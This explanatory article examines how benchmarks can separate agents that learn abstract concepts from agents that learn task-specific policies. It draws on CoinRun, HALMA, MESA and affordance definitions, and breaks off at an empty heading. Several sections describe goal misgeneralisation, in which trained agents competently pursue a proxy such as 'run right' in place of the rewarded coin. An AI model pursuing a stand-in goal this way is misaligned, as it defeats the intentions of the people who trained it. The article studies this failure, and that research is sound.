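# Whether benchmarks can show that agents learn abstract concepts such as affordances and causal relations rather than task-specific policies

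## What it means to learn a concept instead of a policy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions until the task ends. An agent that scores well may have learned an abstract concept, which is knowledge of a relation or category that applies across situations with different appearances, layouts and goals. Or it may have learned a task-specific policy, which succeeds on the tasks it was trained for but gives the agent no knowledge it can use on others. Both can produce the same score, so several kinds of test try to distinguish them by changing the layout, the objects, the causes or the goal and observing how the agent responds.

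### The basic terms

An environment is the world an agent acts in, with its states, possible actions and rules of change. In a kitchen, for example, the kettle is full or empty, the cook can switch it on, and the water then heats. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents an environment as $\langle S, A, O, T, \Omega \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $O$ is the set of observations an agent can receive, $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\Omega$ gives the probability of each observation. Observations are listed separately from states because an agent seldom sees the whole state (the cook can't see into a covered pot).

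None of the five includes a goal. Goals are usually set through reward, a number that the agent receives for certain outcomes and is trained to increase. An agent might be rewarded for making tea on Monday and soup on Tuesday in the same kitchen, and if it knows how the stove works, it can use that knowledge on both days. A policy is a rule, learned or written, that determines what an agent does in each situation; "when the kettle clicks off, pour" is part of one. A level is one playable instance of an environment, such as this kitchen with the cups in the left-hand cupboard.

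The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the noun "affordance" for what the surroundings offer a particular animal, whether helpful or harmful. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, whatever its colour. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench may be a seat for one but not the other.

A causal relation holds between two things when intervening to change one changes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the standard example of a correlation that is not causal, a barometer and a storm. Barometer readings and storms are correlated because air pressure affects both, but turning the barometer's needle by hand does not cause a storm. An agent that only watched barometers could forecast storms quite well without learning that moving the needle has no effect on them.

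A concept can be about an affordance or a causal relation. In *HALMA*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe abstract concepts as knowledge of "what it is" and "what can be done with it", and expect this knowledge to hold up in scenarios unlike those of training. Only this expectation makes it possible to test whether an agent has learned a concept instead of a policy.

### One behaviour, many rules

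Suppose an agent can face 1,000 distinct situations and has four possible moves in each. A deterministic policy is then a list of 1,000 moves, one per situation. A test that covers 900 of those situations determines at most 900 of the moves. The other 100 could be anything, so $4^{100}$ policies, roughly $10^{60}$, would make the same moves on the test.

Most of these policies make no sense outside the test, and every training method favours some rules over others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias. A good score can therefore still be evidence of what an agent learned, despite the number of these policies. But to conclude from the score that the agent learned this rule, we also need a premise about which rules the training tends to produce, and the score doesn't provide one.

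Even a test that covered all 1,000 situations would not show how the agent chooses its moves, because a table of 1,000 stored moves can produce exactly the same behaviour as a short program that works out each move from the positions of the objects. Telling them apart requires changing the environment or looking inside the agent. Warrier and colleagues similarly criticise benchmarks that reward finished tasks, because these measure success, which may come from memorised policies.

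In machine learning, the practical version of this problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data kept out of training but drawn from the same source. The paper compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. If all we know is that $x + y = 10$, then $x$ could be 3 or 8. The researchers retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The retrained versions of each system scored about the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe for particular kinds of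 failure.

In D'Amour and colleagues' cases, a predictor with the right structure may do as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it produces that predictor. This differs from the better-known problem in which a shortcut (a rule that gives right answers without using the concept) does better than the concept on the training data.

### Keys and doors

A small invented example makes it easier to see which tests help. Every training level has two rooms side by side. The agent starts at the far left of the left-hand room, which holds a yellow key and a blue key. A locked yellow door leads to the right-hand room, which contains a green goal tile. The yellow key, the door and the goal tile are always in the same row, and the blue key is always in a different one. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it, and opens a locked door by walking into it with the key of the same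 colour.

This is close to environments that researchers use. In MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, colour links keys to doors, and *COvolve* (2026) describes a version with up to six colours. The key-and-door variant in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives reward only for reaching the goal, not for taking the key or unlocking the door. An agent there has to either work out what the key is for or find some habit that gets it to the goal anyway.

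Agent A has learned "go to the yellow object, then right", where the yellow object is the nearest one. Agent B has learned "a key opens the door of its colour" and uses this rule to plan its moves.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Does the score separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | No |
| New layouts, key and door still in one row | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | No |
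| New layouts, key and door in different rows | Takes the key, walks into the wall | Reaches the goal | Yes |
| Yellow and blue swapped throughout | Takes the yellow key, walks into the wall | Takes the blue key, reaches the goal | Yes |
| Key useless because the door already stands open | Fetches the key, then reaches the goal | Walks straight to the goal | Only if the score counts steps |
| Key useless because a lever now works the lock | Takes the key, stops at the door | Takes the key, stops at the door | Not on the first attempt |
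| New goal: fetch a ball from a corner of the right-hand room | Opens the door, walks on to the far wall | Opens the door, fetches the ball | Yes, if B can take in a new goal |

The second row is troubling because it describes an ordinary held-out test. The agent has never seen the levels, but A and B still score the same on them, because the levels come from the same source as the training levels and keep the regularity that A depends on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a stand-in for it lead to different results. In its example, an agent in a maze gets reward for collecting chests and needs a key for each one. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake does about as well as one that values only chests, because every key is worth having. With 10 keys and 3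 chests, it wastes time on long detours for keys it doesn't need. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of switch in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

In the lever row, however, B fails because its concept was true of the training environment but is false of this one. A person would probably try the key first as well. The second attempt might distinguish A from B, because an agent that can revise its beliefs would then look for another way in. In the last row, B also needs a way to receive a goal and a way to plan, because "A key opens the door of its colour" is knowledge about the environment and does not by itself determine what to do. An agent could have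 the concept and still fail the test because it lacks one of these.

An agent can pass both the different-rows test and the colour swap without learning that keys unlock doors. Agent C, for example, has learned only to fetch whatever has the door's colour and then go to the door. To detect this, evaluators would have to place a yellow ball near the start and see whether C fetches it instead of the key.

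An agent can learn something more general than its training cases without clearly having learned the intended concept. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in Box-World, a room in which coloured keys open locks of the same colour and most boxes hold the key to another box. During training, certain key-lock pairs appeared only on dead-end branches. On levels that required those pairs to reach the goal, an agent whose network compares every object with every other solved 97%, while a control agent without that component solved 13%. The control was also weaker on the training levels (under 75%, against over 98%), but that hardly accounts for a fall to 13%. So the first agent had learned something more general than a list of pairs. It is less clear that it had learned "unlocking", since it could have simply matched colours. To address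 this confound, Zambaldi and colleagues examined the network on inputs with arbitrary key-lock pairings and found that it still linked keys to the locks they open.

Agent A also has a real counterpart. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). This suggests that the agent had learned "yellow" rather than "line".

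Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked that reading by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one batch of 100, the agents differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, but when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still chose the gem. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow target through either the red or the green channel. The explanation that best fits the results is that some agents learned to use the red channel and others the green. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only about half of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line.

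The test allowed for only two rules, following colour or following shape, but most of the agents seem to have followed a third. No person would think of that rule, because people don't see the channels separately. The table above has the same weakness, since it compares only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from a similar gap and argues that skill at a task does not show how well a system generalises. Skill also depends on the knowledge developers built in and on the system's experience, which for most systems is its training data. Developers can increase both more or less at will, and this hides how much the system can do by itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks that grew out of the paper, says that developers can "buy" skill this way. Chollet's extreme example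 is a hashtable, which pairs stored inputs with stored answers and, with enough entries, performs well without generalising at all. Chess programs, similarly, came to beat the best human players, but what made them good at chess was of little use for anything else.

The argument implies that the key-and-door tests in the table can stop being informative. If A's developers read the table and add levels with every colour and every arrangement of rows to the training set, the new agent may pass all of those tests with a separate habit for each case, so passing would no longer show that it had learned the concept. What a test can show depends on what the agent has already met, so Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that its developers did not foresee either. Chollet also grades generalisation by distance. Local generalisation extends to new examples of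 a known task, broad generalisation to a wide range of related tasks without further human help, and extreme generalisation to tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier.

Chollet proposes defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. The ARC puzzles, in which a system must infer a rule from a few examples, are an attempt to measure that efficiency.

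Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, though it accepts that this is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the definition has the merit of being hard to satisfy by adding more training data, but warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Neither objection undermines the narrower claim that a system's skill alone doesn't show how the system acquired it.

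That claim also differs from the distinction between concepts and policies. A programmer could write "a key opens the door of its colour" directly into an agent. The agent would then have the concept and pass every test in the table that B passes, without having learned anything. A quick learner might need only a handful of levels to settle on the policy "go to yellow, then right". Having a concept is separate from being able to acquire new ones, and a benchmark that tests for one may not test for the other.

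Both bear on whether good behaviour in a test will continue in situations the test did not cover. If A has learned its habit and someone moves the door, A will stop succeeding, and nobody could have predicted this from its training scores. Langosco and colleagues point out that failures may be worse when the agent stays competent, because an agent that gets stuck does limited damage, while one that can still navigate and avoid obstacles can pursue the wrong goal effectively. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that a finding about what one trained agent has learned may not hold for the next, even if only the random seed differs.

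## Testing on levels the agent has not trained on

The simplest check on a high score is to give the agent levels it has never played. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, the usual benchmarks used to have the same levels for training and testing. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) argued that scores from the same levels used in training show little about how well an agent generalises, and they built a game called CoinRun to measure generalisation.

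### The generalisation gap

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and know which ones the agent has played.

To run the test, researchers generate $n$ levels and train the agent on those alone. They then stop the training, so that the agent can't adapt any further, and let it play other levels from the same program. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two average scores:

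$$G(n) = S_{\text{train}}(n) - S_{\text{test}}(n)$$

Cobbe and colleagues measured it for training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and for an unlimited supply from which the agent met about 2 million different levels. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets. These are some of the results for the better of their two main network designs, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap |
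|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

An agent trained on 100 levels completed almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones. This gap between training and new levels nearly disappeared with 4,000 training levels. A maze game in the same paper required far more training levels. Its gap was still 11.7 points with 16,000 training mazes and fell below one point only with 64,000.

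The gap between training and test scores is informative only alongside the test score. After training on 16,000 CoinRun levels, the weaker network design had a gap of just 1.7 points, but it solved only 87.6% of the new levels. Its gap had shrunk partly because it did worse on the training levels, solving 89.2% of them, compared with 99.5% when it trained on 100 levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun, under the name Procgen. Each game's program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. In almost every game, agents overfitted small training sets, doing much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Training agents on so many sets takes a lot of computation, so the paper recommends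 a standard test with 500 training levels per game.

The Procgen paper also shows that a benchmark without new levels can be misleading. In one experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and advanced only after completing each one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but their scores collapsed when the researchers put the levels in random order.

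### What new levels rule out

A high score on new levels is good evidence against memorisation, because a policy that consists of stored moves for particular levels has none for a level it hasn't met. Training scores provide further evidence. In many Procgen games, once the number of training levels passed a certain threshold, adding more improved agents' scores on those levels, even though there was more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as an unplanned curriculum. That explanation only makes sense if what an agent learns on one level helps it on another.

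But an agent will also pass the test if it learns a shortcut that works on every level the program can produce, as agent A did with the keys and doors. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run right without dying" earn the same reward on every level. As $n$ grows, the gap goes to zero for both. Even the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels, which solved 98.3% of new ones, could have learned either. Testing it on another million levels would make that score more precise but wouldn't show which one it learned.

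### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues separated the two rules by moving the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Memorisation was an unlikely explanation, since 10,000 levels had been enough to close the gap in Procgen.

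The paper's term for this is goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that falls into the lava has a different problem, a failure of capability. The formal definition compares two explanations of a run $\tau$. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its runs,

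$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

A 20-by-20 grid is small enough to calculate the probability that a run is goal-directed. That probability was 0.9999 for runs to the goal's former location and 0.07 for runs that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised path. The calculation is infeasible for CoinRun, so the diagnosis there depends on watching what the agent does.

"Low reward" is also hard to make precise, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never formally specifies it. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by counting how often agents would have touched an invisible coin, and found that their agents missed real coins somewhat less often than this baseline. A later paper titled *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar comparison, in which the standard agent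 got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents missed it far less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

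There seems to be no general answer to how much training levels must vary to stop an agent from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a reliable place to find the cheese.

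Moving the coin shows that the agents weren't pursuing it, but "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both still fit their behavior. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept going right. But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. So the agent's movements depended on direction and its reward estimates on the wall, and neither depended on the coin.

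### Why ordinary training permits this

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a proof that helps explain the CoinRun result. Suppose total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the proportion of training levels that are distinguishing, meaning that the intended goal and its stand-in require different behavior. A policy that pursues only the stand-in can lose reward only on those levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, a policy that ignores the intended goal can count as fully trained.

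The same arithmetic applies to testing. If 1% of the held-out levels have a moved coin, ignoring the coin lowers an agent's score by at most one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Evaluators therefore have to report results on those levels separately or make many more of them. The proof concerns only what training permits, not what it usually produces, and the 2% result suggests that agents can do much better than the worst case.

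The paper's own remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the shortfall between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the level:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $V(\pi, \theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps producing them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. In theory, an agent trained this way to within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. In experiments, agents trained with current approximations of the method were more robust than agents trained in the ordinary way, but still misgeneralised in some cases.

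This kind of testing requires a program that can generate the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct on them. The original CoinRun program always puts the coin on the right, so an adversary would have no distinguishing levels to choose. *CoinRun* takes a different approach with an agent called ACE, which keeps learning on the changed levels without reward information. The paper reports that ACE learned to go for the coin. However, ACE had already experienced the change, so its success is not the same evidence as success on a first encounter.

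### Tests built from an agent's own experience

Researchers had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they could test this by moving it. Xie and colleagues tried to make the choice of test depend less on such guesses. In their benchmark, HALMA, a program records what each agent encountered in training and then constructs problems from what it didn't encounter.

The agent moves through a maze it never sees, using a panel of coloured handwritten digits. The colour stands for a direction and the digit for a distance, so a red 5 and a red 3 mean a wall five squares to the left and a crossing three squares to the left. Other colours give the distance to the goal. At each crossing the panel also includes a symbol for the correct turn. The agent picks a direction and then a move of up to three squares, or a chain of up to five such moves, but it sees nothing until the chain ends. It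 receives a penalty for running into a wall.

On its first attempt at a maze, an ideal agent stops at each crossing to read the symbol. To stop there, it must know that 3 is less than 5, because the smaller of two digits in the same colour always belongs to the crossing. On later attempts at the same maze, it combines consecutive moves in the same direction to save steps.

The concepts to learn are thus the natural numbers with addition, subtraction, equality and order, as they apply to moving around. A red 5 affords a move of up to five squares to the left, which is HALMA's version of an affordance. Moving two squares to the left turns the red 5 into a red 3, which is its version of a causal relation. (The rules of the environment stay fixed throughout, whereas Alchemy and CausalWorld, two benchmarks of causal learning, also vary its causal properties.)

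Xie and colleagues distinguish perceptual generalisation (to new images of digits and new combinations of shape and colour), conceptual generalisation (to new relations between numbers) and algorithmic generalisation (using the concepts to explore and plan efficiently in a new maze). These build on each other, so a failure on a maze could come from any of them. To rule out perceptual failures, the researchers gave some agents the exact identity of every digit and colour instead of an image. They also measured the share of moves that are valid, the share of attempts that reach the goal, and efficiency, which compares the ideal number of steps with the number the agent took.

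The conceptual tests come in three kinds:

- A semantic test presents a familiar relation in a new form. An agent that has seen 3 and 5 together in red might now see them in green.
- An affordance test uses a pair of digits that the agent has never seen side by side but could work out from its own moves, for example because it once moved two squares and saw a 5 become a 3.
- An analogy test requires transitivity. An agent that has met 6 < 7 and 7 < 8 now has to act on 6 < 8, having already met a complete example with 3, 4 and 5.

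The program turns each relation into a maze. For 6 < 8, it puts a crossing six squares away and a wall eight squares away, so an agent that misjudges the relation may run past the crossing and miss the symbol.

All agents trained on 100 mazes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, followed by efficiency, for the agents that received exact digits. One had a plain network; one had an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier steps; one had a Transformer, which uses attention to compare all the items in the panel with each other; and one had both an LSTM and a Transformer.

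| Test | Plain | Memory | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 99 / 72 | 57 / 51 | 94 / 68 | 72 / 64 |
| New random mazes | 51 / 55 | 58 / 45 | 83 / 58 | 54 / 40 |
| Semantic: known pair in a new colour | 25 / 7 | 63 / 26 | 43 / 12 | 78 / 35 |
| Affordance: pair implied by one move | 42 / 15 | 60 / 29 | 37 / 14 | 58 / 27 |
| Analogy | 35 / 12 | 48 / 22 | 42 / 14 | 42 / 22 |

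The share of valid moves also fell on new random mazes, from 85–95% in training to 62–76%. So the agents had only partly learned which moves a digit allows, even though they could read every digit perfectly.

Agents that had to read the images did much worse. The best of them reached the goal in 76% of attempts on the training mazes and 14% on new random ones, and none reached it even once in the conceptual tests. These zeros are weak evidence about whether the agents can learn to compare numbers, because an agent has to tell digits apart before it can compare them. One of the agents used a vision system that could find and redraw the digits very well, but a simple classifier trained on the system's internal code identified the digit only about half the time.

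These tests exclude shortcuts better than new layouts do in one respect. An agent could learn a separate response to each pair of digits (such as "for red 3 and red 5, go three left") and do well on any new maze that reuses those pairs, but it would have no learned response to a new pair. The attention agent reached the goal in 83% of attempts on random mazes but only about 40% on the conceptual tests, a weakness that would not have shown up in the ordinary held-out score.

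Reaching the goal is still weak evidence that an agent has the concept. The agents with memory kept their goal rates up, but Xie and colleagues suggest that they may have learned to get out of dead ends after missing the symbol. An agent could also move one square at a time, so that it never overshot a crossing and saw every symbol without comparing any digits. Efficiency is the better measure because it penalises both strategies, and no agent got above 35% on it in the tests in the table. With more training, on 1,000 mazes, all four agents reached the goal about 80% of the time, but the efficiency of those with memory was still only around 45%. Ma (2020), in *Inspecting Generalization of Reinforced Learners*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, adds that agents with memory or attention generalise well if they can't chain moves at all, and argues that affordance is only an interesting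 idea when there are many structured actions to choose from.

Efficiency might not reveal another shortcut. Small digits are far more common than large ones in HALMA. In the training mazes, 1 appears more than 4,000 times and 9 fewer than 100 times. An agent that chose the more familiar digit would nearly always pick the smaller one, even in a pair it had never seen. It would find the crossings efficiently without any notion of "less than", although this shortcut would not help it join up moves afterwards.

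The low scores are hard to interpret too. Dead ends averaged five squares deep in the test mazes and two in training, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with new relations. The program also tailors the tests to each agent's experience, so two agents may face different problems. In one affordance test the memory agent scored 100% and the plain agent 7%, but part of that gap could come from differences in the mazes. HALMA's tests target concepts better than a random set of new levels would, but they change too many things at once to show exactly why an agent fails.

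### One change at a time

More recent benchmarks try to test each kind of change separately. One example is *MESA* (2026), a simulated test for robot arms that follow written instructions such as "put the orange in the basket". Wilcox, Chang and colleagues train every policy on the same 70 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, and then run five sets of tests. One set uses the training tasks, and each of the other four changes a single aspect. The table shows the results for π0.5, a robot model with extensive earlier training and the strongest of the seven policies they tested.

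| Test set | What is new | Success | Language following |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA-70 | Only the arrangement and the surrounding objects | 62.8% | 87.6% |
| Spatial | Object lies in a part of the table not used for it in training | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| Instance | A different object of a familiar kind | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| Composite | A new combination of familiar steps | 46.7% | 81.5% |
| Category | A kind of object absent from the training tasks | 26.4% | 44.1% |

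On the ten tasks in the spatial set, π0.5 succeeded 73.0% of the time with objects in familiar places and 4.4 points less often with objects in unfamiliar places. This drop is the generalisation gap for one kind of change, with the tasks held constant. π0.5 appears to do better with objects in unfamiliar places only because these ten tasks are easy. Another model, GR00T-N1.6, dropped from 46.0% to 23.2% in the same comparison, which suggests that it had depended heavily on where objects were in training. With new objects of a familiar kind, π0.5's success rate fell by about ten points.

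MESA also blocks an obvious shortcut in advance. If an apple only ever appeared when the instruction was about apples, a policy could ignore the instruction and grab the apple. Every scene therefore contains objects for several possible tasks. This makes it possible to count how often a robot competently does the wrong thing, much as CoinRun agents competently ran past the coin. If $S$ is the success rate and $D$ the rate at which the robot completes one of the other tasks instead, then the language-following rate is

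$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

For π0.5 on new kinds of object, $L$ is 44.1%, so more than half of the tasks it completed were the wrong ones. The averages imply that it did a wrong task in about a third of all runs, compared with about 9% on the training tasks. The robot could clearly still grasp and place things, but it seems to have had trouble connecting the word in the instruction with the unfamiliar object. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses runs in which the robot goes for the right object and drops it, because these count towards neither $S$ nor $D$.

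To make the training more varied, Wilcox and colleagues also added demonstrations of 736 more tasks, keeping the number of training steps the same. An older model, π0, gained 12 points on new positions, but the extra tasks otherwise made little difference, and π0.5 got slightly worse on most of the test sets. They hypothesize that the extra tasks varied the wrong things. The CoinRun results fit this hypothesis well. Agents learned nothing about the coin from 100,000 levels with the coin on the right, but they did learn about it when it was moved in 2% of the levels.

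A held-out test assumes that researchers know what the agent has already seen, which is no longer true for these robots. A CoinRun agent started with no prior training, and the researchers had a complete list of the levels it had played. The stronger policies in MESA build on models already trained on huge collections of images and text, so an object that doesn't appear in the 70 training tasks may still be familiar to the model. Wilcox and colleagues intend this, since they expect a policy to draw on that earlier knowledge. But it means that success with a "new" kind of object may come from a concept the robot had before it trained on those tasks.

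## Testing whether an agent knows what objects allow it to do

A robot that fails with an unfamiliar object may not recognise the object, or may recognise it without knowing what actions it allows. MESA's new objects don't separate these two problems, and HALMA's affordance tests changed the mazes along with the relations between digits. To test knowledge of affordances by itself, researchers have to change what objects allow and keep everything else the same, or change the goal and keep what objects allow the same. Both approaches require a precise definition of what an object allows.

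### Intents and affordances

*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) starts from the intent of an action, which is the outcome the action is supposed to have. A coffee machine affords making coffee because an agent that uses the machine ends up with coffee. This is true even if the agent is about to sleep and has no use for it.

Formally, an intent $I_a$ gives, for each state $s$, the probability distribution over next states that action $a$ is supposed to produce. Let $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the distribution that it really produces. The intent is satisfied to degree $\varepsilon$ in state $s$ if

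$$d\big(I_a(s),\, T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The affordance is the set of state-action pairs that satisfy the intent to degree $\varepsilon$.

Take a room of three by three squares with a wall all the way round. An agent can try to move up, down, left or right from each square, which makes 36 state-action pairs, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The intent of each move is to be one square further in that direction. (Next to a wall, the intended square is inside the wall, so we count it as a state that the agent never reaches.) From the middle square all four moves work, and the distance is 0. If the agent tries to go left from the top left corner, the intent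 puts probability 1 on a square in the wall while the environment puts probability 1 on the corner, so

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1$$

Three moves fail at each of the four walls, which leaves 24 pairs in the affordance for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. If the robot always jumped two squares, its affordance in the same room would contain only 12 pairs.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ matters when actions are unreliable. If the floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in place, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big((1-p) + (1-p)\big) = 1 - p$. With $p = 0.9$, the distance is 0.1, so the affordance still has 24 pairs when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but is empty when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, even though nine moves in ten succeed.

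This definition doesn't include reward. If the goal moves from one corner of the room to another, the 24 pairs stay the same, but the best move from the middle square changes. An agent that learned only a policy for the old goal will walk to the wrong corner, while one that learned the affordance still has to find the new goal but can skip the 12 moves that go nowhere. Khetarpal and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by learning and planning with only the afforded pairs. The bound gets tighter with more data and with fewer pairs to learn about, and looser as $\varepsilon$ grows.

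Evaluators can also keep the goal and change the affordance. If they put a thin wall between the middle square and the one to its right, 22 pairs remain, and a policy that goes right from the middle gets stuck. An agent that knows what walls do can go around the wall if it can see it. If the wall is invisible, even an agent with the right concept will walk into it once, just as agent B failed once when a lever replaced the key. The test therefore needs to make the change visible or give the agent a second attempt.

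The definition covers the environment and the agent's body, but not what the agent knows. Someone also has to specify the intents, which is easy for moves on a grid but harder for actions in a kitchen.

### A new goal with the same affordances

In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) changed the goal on simulated web pages from the MiniWoB++ benchmark. An agent sees each page as an image and has to follow an instruction by clicking or dragging. At every step it chooses from 4,096 actions (four types of action at each of 1,024 positions on the page), nearly all of which do nothing useful.

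Cherif and colleagues' method, CoGA, uses GPT-4o, a model that takes both images and text, to write a program that lists the actions worth considering on a page. A separate agent then learns the task by trial and error, choosing only from that list. They distinguish intents from goals. On a page with tabs, the goal might be to click tab 1, but the intent is to click a tab. The program therefore lists all the tabs, and the agent has to learn which one to click for a given instruction.

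The researchers define a task family as a set of tasks with the same affordances but different best policies. For example, two tasks use the same page, with buttons marked ONE and TWO. In click-test-2 the agent has to click one of them, depending on the instruction, while in click-button-sequence it has to click ONE and then TWO. They gave the program written for click-test-2 to an agent learning click-button-sequence, and did the same with two other pairs of tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

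| Task being learned | No program | Program written for this task | Program from a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| click-button-sequence | 3.0 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| focus-text-2 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| click-checkboxes-large | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Only the top row is very informative, because results without a program varied widely between runs on focus-text-2 and no agent did well on click-checkboxes-large. On click-button-sequence, the borrowed program raised success from 3.0% to 23.7%. A reused policy can't explain this improvement, because only the program was carried over, and it lists the buttons without their order. The borrowed program even did better than the task's own, but this may just mean that GPT-4o happened to write a better program for one page than for its counterpart.

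The experiment shows that affordance knowledge is reusable, but GPT-4o supplied that knowledge and the agent didn't learn it. The knowledge is also rather shallow, because the programs find objects by comparing the page with saved pictures of them, and Cherif and colleagues say that this works only if the objects keep the same shape. The programs might miss a button drawn in another style. It would also have been useful to train an agent on click-test-2 and test its policy on click-button-sequence. The definition predicts that the policy would fail where the program helped, but the experiment tested only whether the program helped.

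### The same instruction with different affordances

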